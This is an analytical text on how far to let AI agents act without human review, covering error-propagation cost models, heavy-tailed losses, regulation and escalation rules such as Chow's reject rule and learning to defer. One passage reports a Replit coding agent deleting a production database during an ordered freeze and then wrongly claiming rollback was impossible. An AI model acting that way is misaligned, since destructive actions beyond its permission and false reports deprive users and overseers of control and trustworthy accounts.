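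For an agent whose harm is exactly a third of the review cost, the best share is 0.67, not the 0.78 the book reports, which is the share for a ratio of 0.3. The book's share of 0.08 for a ratio of 0.8 is correct, but the mixed policy is hardly worth setting up because its total cost is 0.99, against 1.00 for full review. Contrary to the book, full autonomy can be worthwhile even when errors spread. This happens if h/c is below 1/(1 + 2β), which is 0.25 here, because the formula then gives a share above 1.

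Elsewhere the book advises companies to spend no more than about a third of the expected loss on controls, following Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result for information security. But in the book's own model, at a ratio of 0.8, the cheapest policy spends 0.92 on review, which is 46% of the 2.0 loss an agent would cause without review. Gordon and Loeb's limit depends on the returns to protection falling steeply, but in T(a) they fall gently.

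Running costs can also change the best share. In the worked example, it drops from 0.78 to 0.67 if each unreviewed action needs an extra 0.1 in computing for retries and self-checks.

The form of the spreading term is a guess, and it doesn't fit the purchasing example well. A reviewer who notices the inflated price can end the whole run, so even light review prevents many bad orders. If somebody checks one order in ten at random, the expected number of bad orders falls from 40 to about nine. With β = 39, T(a) gives 40 at full autonomy, but it still gives about 32 at one check in ten. Where errors repeat because of a single cause that a reviewer can spot and remove, the model underestimates the benefit of the first few checks.

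### The safety-cost frontier

Plotting the table with task cost (here, only review) on the horizontal axis and expected harm on the vertical axis gives the safety-cost frontier, the set of policies for which harm cannot be lowered without raising task cost. The curve starts at the upper left with full autonomy, where task cost is zero and harm is 0.75. It falls steeply at first, passes through the best policy (0.22, 0.51) and the half-and-half policy (0.50, 0.26), and flattens towards full review, where task cost is 1 and harm is zero. No policy in this model lies below the curve, and a company whose policy lies above it could lower harm without raising task cost, or lower task cost without raising harm.

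The slope of the frontier shows how much harm each additional dollar of review prevents. The first dollar spent on review after full autonomy prevents $1.20 of harm, while the last dollar before full review prevents only 30 cents. At the cheapest policy, another dollar of review prevents exactly a dollar of harm. If errors didn't spread, the frontier would be a straight line from 0.30 down to zero, and every dollar of review would prevent 30 cents of harm.

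Total cost is the sum of the two coordinates, so policies far apart on the curve can have the same total cost. An autonomous share of 0.56 and full autonomy both have a total cost of 0.75, but the 0.56 share causes 59% less harm. A manager who suspects that the estimate of S is too low has good reason to prefer the 0.56 share, and a manager with a cap on harm would choose whichever point on the curve meets the cap.

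An imperfect reviewer shifts the frontier and can remove the case for a mixed policy in the worked example. With a catch rate of 0.8, as in the refund example, the first dollar spent on review prevents only 96 cents of harm, so full autonomy is the cheapest policy. Some review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 83% of harmful actions, even before counting false blocks.

When reviewers get worse, a company minimising cost uses less human review, but one that must meet a reliability target needs more, until it can no longer meet the target. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tests when companies can safely deploy agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.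 Among the policies that did deploy it, the highest reliability was 0.775.

Srivastava and Sah define their frontier with total cost instead of task cost. This excludes every policy more autonomous than the one with the lowest total cost, because such a policy has both a higher total cost and more harm. In the worked example, this excludes every policy with a share above 0.78. Using task cost keeps those policies under consideration, which is safer when people disagree about how much weight to give harm, since total cost already includes that weight.

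*The Stochastic Gap* derives a frontier from a log of a company's purchasing cases, plotting the average number of human interventions per case against the share of cases completed safely. A rule passes a step to a person when past cases make the next step hard to predict, and a stricter rule raises both numbers. Predictions of the agent's accuracy on later cases, based on the log, had an average error of 3.4 percentage points. A company could therefore sketch part of its frontier before it deploys an agent. But a step that departs from past practice is not necessarily harmful, and the log does not show how much harm a harmful step would cause.

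### Estimates of the propagation factor

Nobody appears to have measured β in a real deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the parameters of its model "are not estimated anywhere". The closest measurements come from benchmarks, and they imply very different values.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues calculated from the text of the runs that teams amplified errors 17.2 times when their members worked separately and unchecked, and 4.4 times when a central agent checked the members' work. Reading 17.2 as 1 + β gives β = 16.2 and lowers the best share in the worked example to 0.07. But the unchecked teams failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, a ratio of only 1.18. Reading that ratio as 1 +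 β gives β = 0.18 and makes full autonomy the best policy. Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other factors. The task-level ratio seems the better guide to harm, because errors in the transcript hurt a company only when they lead to bad outcomes, but neither ratio measures the effect of having a person review a share of the work.

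How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of error and the length of the job. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had a Claude model work through chains of calculations, with one error inserted at the first stage. Errors such as corrupted context or a premature action spoiled an average of 0.93 later stages in three-stage chains and 4.67 in seven-stage chains. A broken tool spoiled none, because the model redid the calculation without the tool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly a result of the task design, since a wrong number early in a chain of calculations makes the later ones wrong. A single β for an agent that does both short and long jobs would be a crude average of different rates of spread.

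In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), Yu, Lu and colleagues tried to predict how far errors spread without running the whole system each time. They measured how each agent in a team responded to a planted error, then combined the responses along the paths by which the agents pass on their work. The predicted rankings of conditions by how much errors spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. These predictions could help people decide which agent to check first. They don't supply β, because even a correct ranking doesn't show how much worse one condition is than another, and the scores describe changes in answers to quiz-like questions.

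*ReCAPA* (2026) comes closer to a usable definition. Its "error propagation rate" is the increase in the probability of an error a given number of steps after an earlier one. A second measure tracks how quickly that increase fades. A company could calculate both from its own logs if someone labels each step as right or wrong.

Records of failed jobs suggest that errors last long enough to spread because agents don't act on the evidence against them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it, much as Knight's staff ignored the 97 emails. A reviewer who read that evidence might have stopped many of these runs early. But the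 sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every error that an agent noticed and fixed, and an estimate of β based on it would be too high. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows agents through long software projects, also found that inherited errors make up a growing share of the problems in later stages.

The book proposes that readers log an agent's actions for a week and estimate β themselves. A week at one autonomy level gives only the product h(1 + βa), which many combinations of h and β can produce, so the shop would need data from two levels. If unreviewed refunds cost it $1.05 each on average when it reviews half of them, and $1.50 each when it reviews none, then h is $0.60 and β is 1.5. The comparison isn't valid if the manager gave the agent more autonomy because it had improved, since h would then differ between the two periods.

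## How severity, reliability and risk tolerance change the best level

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models how errors spread. With a review cost of 1 and a propagation factor of 1.5, full autonomy has the lowest cost when h, the expected harm of one unreviewed action, is 0.25, and full review has the lowest cost when h is 1. Since h is the error rate p times the severity S, a fourfold rise in either p or S can change the best level from full autonomy to full review.

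In the model, p and S matter only through their product, h. An agent that makes a $100 mistake once in 100 actions has an h of $1, as does one that makes a $1 million mistake once in a million actions. A company would learn within days how often the $100 mistakes happen, and could easily pay for them. The $1 million mistake might not happen for years, so the company would have little idea of its probability, and a single one could put it out of business.

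### Severity: what an average hides

Losses are heavy-tailed when a small share of the mistakes causes most of the losses. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong refunds cost the shop $100 each, and in the remaining one the agent accidentally refunds a whole product line, which costs $900,100. The average is still $1,000, as in the running example, so review still saves $13.51 per refund. But if the shop issues 10,000 refunds a month, about 200 of them are wrong, and in 82% of months those 200 don't include an expensive one. In such a month, the manager sees only mistakes that cost $100, which is below the break-even severity of $156, and could reasonably decide to stop the reviews. The chance of going a whole year without an expensive mistake is 9%.

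Real losses seldom come in only two sizes. The Pareto distribution is a common model of heavy-tailed losses. It gives the probability that a loss exceeds s as (s₀/s)^k, where s₀ is the smallest possible loss and a lower k makes large losses more likely. With s₀ = $100 and k = 1.1, the average loss is $1,100 but the median is only $188, and the costliest 1% of mistakes account for about two-thirds of the expected loss. If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A company can't lose more than it has, so its average is still finite, but it depends mostly on that limit and hardly at all on the size of a typical mistake.

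Irreversibility is a common cause of heavy tails, because a mistake does far more harm when nobody can undo it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. By his account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

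The loss could have been anything from an unpleasant afternoon to the whole database, and the delete command would have been the same. For an action like this, severity is itself an average:

S = (1 − u) × cost of restoring + u × permanent loss

where u is the probability that restoring fails. If restoring costs $500, a permanent loss costs $1 million and u is 1%, then S is $10,495, although 99 deletions out of 100 cost only $500. If the company tests its backups and gets u down to 0.1%, S falls to about $1,500. That lowers the expected loss as much as making the agent seven times more reliable would, and is probably a lot easier. Masad's fix works in a similar way, because a mistaken deletion in a development database destroys only test data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which left the agent with permission to delete. His experience is also a reason not to take an agent's word for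 u.

Permanent losses also make it harder to recover from setting the level too high. A company that gives an agent too much autonomy over reversible actions will see the mistakes, repair them and lower the level. If the first mistake is permanent, lowering the level afterwards doesn't undo the loss. So when nobody knows p, review is worth more than the harm it prevents, because a wrong action that a reviewer stops also provides evidence about the agent, with almost no harm done.

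### Reliability: the evidence needed to drop review

Solving the review rule for p gives the error rate below which review stops paying:

p* = (c + fr) / (dS + fr)

In the running example, p* is 0.31% when a wrong refund costs $1,000, so the agent's 2% error rate is more than six times too high. If a mistake costs $1 million, p* is about three in a million.

To show that an agent is that reliable, the company has to watch it work. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring this bound down to p*, the company needs 3/p* trials without a failure.

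| Loss per mistake | Break-even error rate p* | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.31% | 960 | 3 days |
| $10,000 | 0.031% | 9,600 | 1 month |
| $100,000 | 0.0031% | 96,000 | 10 months |
| $1 million | 0.00031% | 960,000 | 8 years |

With these costs, the company needs about one trial without a failure for every dollar the mistake would cost. For the $1 million mistake, a single failure raises the number of trials needed from about 1 million to about 1.5 million.

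The 95% standard is cautious. A manager who only wants to minimise expected cost can use an average estimate of p instead of an upper bound. If the manager starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, the average estimate after n error-free trials is 1/(n + 2), and about 320,000 such trials would be enough. A manager with good prior reason to expect few errors, for instance because the payment system rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, would need fewer.

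The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same for eight years. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) evaluated 18 language models, 16 of them released after the team finished writing the questions in late July. During the same period, Google retired another model and redirected requests for it to a successor. A shop that used the retired model would have got a new agent without doing anything, and the shop's record of clean refunds would have been evidence about the old one.

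Kelly and colleagues built their test to measure consistency, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

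GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its tries were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time because its failures clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A company that tests its agent on the same refund a thousand times will therefore learn whether the agent is erratic on that refund, but not whether it always gets other refunds wrong. Those thousand tries should count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

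These error rates don't apply directly to a refund agent. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, the models worked without tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Wrong answers in a quiz also harm nobody. But the test's size shows how hard it is to rule out rare disasters with a benchmark. Even if a model had got all 3,264 tries right, we would know only that its error rate on such questions was below about 0.1%, which is 300 times the break-even rate for a $1 million mistake.

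A company can also pay for more reliability by giving the model more computing time to reason. This raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 63% to 81% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35% to 68%. The extra computing time adds to task cost, as a human review does, but it lowers p instead of catching errors afterwards. It helped much more with text than with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by three points on visual ones. A few models barely benefited.

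The best level also depends on the reviewer's reliability and the kind of error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people and models tended to struggle with different categories. The human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weakest at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the testers' best categories. A human reviewer would probably add more by checking how the agent read a customer's photo of a damaged parcel than by checking its arithmetic.

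Adding a human reviewer can make decisions worse when the agent is better than the reviewer overall. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better on their own, and worsened it by 0.54 when the AI was better on its own. Many of those experiments had people form a joint judgement with the AI rather than veto its proposed actions, so the figures don't translate into catch rates. They suggest, though, that the false-block rate f deserves as much attention as the catch rate d once an agent becomes very good.

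Afroogh and colleagues recommend human oversight of all high-risk tasks, even where the AI performs better on average, because a person may stop a rare and very costly error. The review rule supports this only if the person catches enough of these errors. If the AI makes one error in 100,000 decisions and each error costs $1 million, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors saves an expected $2 per decision, which is less than the $2.50 cost of checks and false blocks. A reviewer who catches 80% saves an expected $8 and is worth paying for.

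### Risk tolerance: expected cost, harm caps and the worst cases

Suppose the agent's error rate for $1 million mistakes is exactly at the break-even point, and the shop issues 120,000 refunds a year. Without review, the shop can expect 0.375 of these mistakes a year, at an average cost of $375,000. Reviewing every refund costs $300,000 a year, including false blocks, and the mistakes that get past the reviewer cost another $75,000 on average. The totals are equal, so a manager who minimises expected cost has no preference. But the chance of at least one $1 million mistake in a year is 31% without review and 7% with it. A supermarket chain might reasonably ignore that difference, but a shop with $500,000 in the bank should pay for the reviews, because a single mistake would cost twice what it has.

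The simplest way to take this into account is to cap the expected harm and choose the cheapest policy that stays under the cap. In the model of spreading errors, expected harm per action is ha(1 + βa), and setting this equal to a cap H gives the highest share allowed:

a = (√(1 + 4βH/h) − 1) / (2β)

With c = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5, as before, a cap of 0.25 cuts the share from 0.78 to 0.48, halves the harm and raises total cost by only about 5%.

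| Cap on expected harm | Autonomous share | Review cost | Total cost | Increase in total cost | Implied weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.73 | – | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 5% | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 18% | 1.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 25% | 2.36 |
| 0 (full review) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% | 3.33 |

The last column shows how much the company pays for review, at the margin, to prevent one dollar of harm. A company that chooses a cap of 0.25 acts as if a dollar of harm cost it $1.36. Managers can use this figure to check a cap that somebody picked because it is a round number. If they would never pay $2.36 to prevent a dollar of harm, a cap of 0.05 is too strict. The budget holder will notice a larger increase than the rise in total cost, because review spending more than doubles under the 0.25 cap and invoices don't show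 the harm it prevents.

A cap on expected harm limits only the average, so it treats 375 mistakes of $1,000 a year the same as a 37.5% annual chance of losing $1 million, because both average $375,000 a year. A company worried about the $1 million loss needs to measure losses in bad years separately.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 95% level, it is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. If L is the loss in a year and v is the value that L exceeds with a probability of 5%, then, for losses that vary smoothly,

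CVaR = E[L | L > v]

The threshold v is the value at risk, which many banks use on its own. It shows where the worst 5% of years begin but not how bad they get.

At the break-even point, where the expected costs are equal, review has a much lower CVaR. The worst 5% of years cost an average of $2.15 million without review, because most of them contain two disasters, and $1.35 million with it, including $300,000 for the reviews. But for frequent small mistakes, CVaR is close to the expected cost. An agent that gets 2% of 120,000 refunds wrong makes 2,400 mistakes in an average year and about 2,500 in the worst 5% of years, provided the mistakes are independent.

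If disasters happen in fewer than one year in 20, all of the losses fall within the worst 5% of years, so the 95% CVaR is 20 times the expected loss. The shop pays for reviews every year, so their cost is not multiplied. A manager who looked only at CVaR would therefore keep reviewing until the error rate was 20 times lower, about 0.16 in a million, and would need some 19 million clean trials as evidence. Few people are that cautious. A common compromise is to minimise

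(1 − w) × expected cost + w × CVaR

where w is the weight on the worst cases. With w = 0.1, a rare disaster counts for 2.9 times its expected loss. The weakness of any such measure is that it depends on the part of the distribution for which the company has the fewest data. In the refund example with one very expensive mistake in 1,000, a manager who calculated CVaR from a quiet year's records would find nothing to worry about.

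### How much authority people hand over

Early experiments with risk tolerance in mixed teams used simulations. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach a software manager to choose which of two team members should steer through a grid towards a goal. Entering a "failure" square ended the run. The team members were all programs, trained to avoid failure squares to different degrees. The manager chose again whenever the team came within a set distance of a failure square, and a larger distance represented a lower risk tolerance. The manager earned a reward when the team reached the goal, minus a penalty that grew with the number of interventions.

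Fuchs and colleagues scored each run as the number of steps plus the number of interventions, so a lower score is better, and compared the result with the best possible path. The manager usually came close, and in one grid all the teams were within half a point of the best score. In another grid, caution worsened the best possible score, which rose from 8 when the manager never intervened before a failure to 15 when it intervened at a distance of three squares. The team also limited what the manager could achieve. In a maze where the short route passed a failure square, teams of wary members scored 17 when the best possible score was 15, because neither member would take the short route.

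Every team member reached the goal in every test, so the experiment measured the downside of caution but not the harm that caution prevents. It also set the manager's risk tolerance in advance. Researchers have since studied how much authority real people are willing to give language-model agents, and those results are less clear-cut.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 developers and kept usable answers from 448, which they split into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three language models rated the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept in each response, and on a sample their ratings closely matched those of two researchers. In 74% of the responses,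 the developer would let AI do no more than produce work for approval. In 10%, the developer would let it go ahead unless they objected, and in 16%, they would let it work with minimal human involvement.

Choudhuri and colleagues looked separately at what predicted whether developers would let AI act, producing work that a developer must approve, and whether they would let it decide, with approval optional. Only letting it decide hands over decision authority. The table shows odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. Values above 1 mean greater willingness, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

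| Trait | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task: importance to the project and to personal goals | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Task: accountability for the outcome | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Task: identification with the work | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Task: mental demands | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| Person: experience with AI | 1.27 | 1.29* |
| Person: risk tolerance | 1.40 | 1.46* |

For a developer who starts with a 26% chance of letting AI decide, an odds ratio of 1.46 raises the chance to about 34%, and 0.78 lowers it to about 22%. These effects are modest, and some are uncertain, such as risk tolerance, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 2.07. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether AI may act, while identity and demands govern whether it may decide. The evidence for such a clear split is weak, because most of the estimates in the two columns are close together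 and their confidence intervals overlap. Risk tolerance, for example, has almost the same estimate in both and only just misses significance for letting AI act.

Severity matters most in the models in the previous sections, but surprisingly, developers were no less willing to give AI authority over tasks that they considered important. Importance is not the same as severity, though, and some developers said in their own words that they limited AI in design and planning partly because mistakes there are hard to reverse. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 58% lower for design and planning than for ordinary development. They were 67% higher for testing, code review and security work, perhaps because checking is already part of such work.

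The effect of mental demands partly fits the review rule. A busy developer's attention is worth more, so c is higher and review is worthwhile less often. But mistakes may also be more likely on a demanding task, which would raise p and justify more review. The survey can't separate these two effects, and it measures what developers said they wanted rather than what they did. It also covers a single company that encourages the use of AI.

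Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded how 73 students carried out 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Fifty of the students could either do the work themselves or ask an AI assistant. These students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, although the researchers had expected them to use it less for riskier operations. The differences between types of operation were not statistically significant (p = 0.086, the probability of differences at least this large arising by chance). About half of the variation in use came from differences between students. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, since a count of messages can't show whether someone used the assistant carefully. The deletions were also exercises in a test application, so the students had little to lose.

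Differences between people were also large in the Microsoft survey. Task and developer traits together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, but adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%. If a company lets each employee choose a level, whether an action gets reviewed will depend on which employee is using the agent. Dizon and colleagues conclude from their own result that designers should build confirmations, previews and undo functions into the agent's path, because they can't assume that users will hold back when an action is destructive.

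### Limits set by law and by consensus

A company's risk tolerance covers its own losses, but other people may bear the harm. If the lender in Srivastava and Sah's example wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may lose a house while the lender loses a little interest. The lender has no reason to include all of that harm in S unless someone makes it pay, so governments set limits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article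 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it can allow an agent to act alone under supervision. The exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt if the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

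The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The amended *Article 113* sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The Council of the EU's text of the amendment refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The shop's refund agent and most coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

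Voluntary guidance covers more agents and is more detailed about what should trigger a review. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and anything the user has restricted. In May 2026, Singapore also hosted an international meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes, which produced principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight allows for graduated autonomy, which means a company can relax the approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. The company should base the change on records of the agent's performance and match the remaining checks to the risk and reversibility of each action.

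Neither the EU law nor the Singapore principles give a numerical threshold for sufficient reliability. In the refund example, a rule that ended reviews after 1,000 error-free refunds would be about right if a mistake cost $1,000. If a mistake cost $1 million, the rule would need to require about 1,000 times as much evidence.

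## Letting the agent act on some steps and escalate others

In the refund example, reviewing every refund was the cheapest policy only because every refund looked equally risky. Suppose the shop can tell routine refunds from unusual ones, such as a claim for a parcel that arrived half empty. Routine refunds make up 90% of the total, and the agent gets 0.2% of them wrong. It gets 18.2% of the unusual ones wrong, so its average error rate is still 2%. Under selective escalation, the agent acts alone where it is likely to be right and passes the other decisions to a person.

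| Policy | Task cost per refund | Expected harm per refund | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Review a random 10% | $0.25 | $18.40 | $18.65 |
| Review the unusual 10% | $0.24 | $5.44 | $5.68 |
| Review everything | $2.49 | $4.00 | $6.49 |

Reviewing only the unusual refunds costs less than reviewing every refund and takes a tenth of the reviewer's time, but it isn't safer, because nobody sees the few mistakes among the routine ones. Reviewing a random tenth of refunds is nearly useless, so almost all the gain comes from knowing which refunds to review.

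### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Chow's machine sorts items into classes and may reject an item instead of classifying it, at a fixed cost. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. In the notation used here, with p(x) as the probability that one particular action x is harmful, the agent should act alone when

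p(x) ≤ c / S

and escalate otherwise. A $2 review and a $1,000 mistake give a limit of 0.2%, so the agent needs to be 99.8% sure. Chow's rule treats the cost of a rejection as constant, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer never errs. Allowing for missed mistakes and false blocks raises the limit to 0.31%, the break-even error rate p* from the previous section. The difference is that the shop now compares p* with the risk of each refund instead of the agent's average.

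To apply the rule, a machine only needs to determine whether its probability of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine with an 80% threshold should answer at both 88% and 96%, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but they usually aren't, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far off.

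### Learning to defer

It is also unwise to assume that the reviewer never errs, especially if the reviewer does badly on the same cases as the machine. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. It should also pass on some cases where its confidence is fairly high, if the doctor knows that illness well.

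Madras and colleagues called this approach learning to defer. The system uses past cases to learn where the person does well or badly, and it tries to minimise the errors the two make together. They proved that Chow's kind of rejection is a special case of this approach, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They also tested it on partly synthetic data with simulated decision makers, some biased against a group or unreliable on certain subgroups. Deferring could make the whole system more accurate and fairer.

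Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors are equally bad and asking is free. The machine should defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(machine is right | x)

Whether a model should escalate a case depends on how likely it is to be right compared with the doctor. In an invented example, a model that is 70% likely to be right about a non-pigmented melanoma should keep the case if the doctor is only 60% likely to be right. If the model is 90% likely to be right about another condition and the doctor is 97% likely, it should pass the case on. When consulting the doctor has a cost, the doctor must be better by a large enough margin to justify it. For example, if a wrong diagnosis costs as much as 20 consultations, the doctor has to be at least five percentage points more likely to be right than the model.

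One way to apply the rule is to train the model first, then estimate how reliable the model and the expert are on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can go wrong when the model is too simple to do well on every case. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A model trained alone to fit both groups does badly on both, when it should be fitted to the smaller group, which the expert can't already handle. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the model and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" as one more possible answer. Training always rewards the correct answer, and rewards deferring only when the expert was right about that case. By 2023, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers had extended this kind of training to several experts, so that a system can also learn which one to ask.

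All of this requires examples of what the expert decides, and an agent's logs rarely contain the right ones. If the agent issued a refund, the log doesn't show what a reviewer would have done with it, and if a reviewer blocked it, nobody learns whether the customer would have complained. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, avoided this problem by using ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. They stopped at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted option at each, such as acting, gathering more information or escalating to a person. They scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes for task completion, interaction cost and irreversible errors. A company can't rerun its live refunds this way, but it could send a small random sample of them to a reviewer regardless of the agent's confidence. That would at least show what the reviewer does with cases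 the agent normally handles alone.

### What language models do when they may escalate

Most language-model agents have had no such training. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models use the option to escalate. Each model had to predict a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers rated a comment as toxic. It usually got a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

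All eight models escalated less when the hint was more accurate, but the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its decisions varied widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated it at 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano and 81% for the largest Qwen model. For two models, the estimate was above 100%, so they would probably escalate most decisions even with a perfect hint. The models had no information about costs in this test, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could see its reviewers' workload double or disappear, even if it kept the same instructions.

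The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was almost right, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

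Overconfidence does more damage when errors are severe. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%, but it will act when that chance is 70%. Acting then has an expected cost of 1.2 reviews, which is only slightly worse than asking. For the $1,000 refund, the same overestimate lowers the threshold from 99.8% to 94.8%, so the agent will risk an expected loss of $52 to save a $2 review. When errors are severe, an agent's confidence would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point to be a safe trigger for escalation, and none of the eight models came close. However, they are all well behind the best current models, and better models may estimate their own accuracy better.

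DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, and measured how often they made the better choice by that measure.

| Information and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

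Training worked better. The Qwen model learned from written examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy and chose correctly about 84% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic of Chow's rule but not the harder task of estimating its own reliability.

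An agent can also decide to escalate partway through a response. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem in which the agent uses incoming signals to update its probability of success and repeatedly chooses whether to continue or hand over to another agent. If the signals are independent given whether the agent will succeed, the best policy is to compare that probability with a threshold that changes over time. This makes sense because the agent can learn more by continuing early in a task than near the end.

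### Fixing an error rate first

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guaranteed error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it in a system called KnowNo, for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" should ask which bowl if there is a metal one and a plastic one on the counter.

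1. A language model lists four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads off the model's confidence in each.
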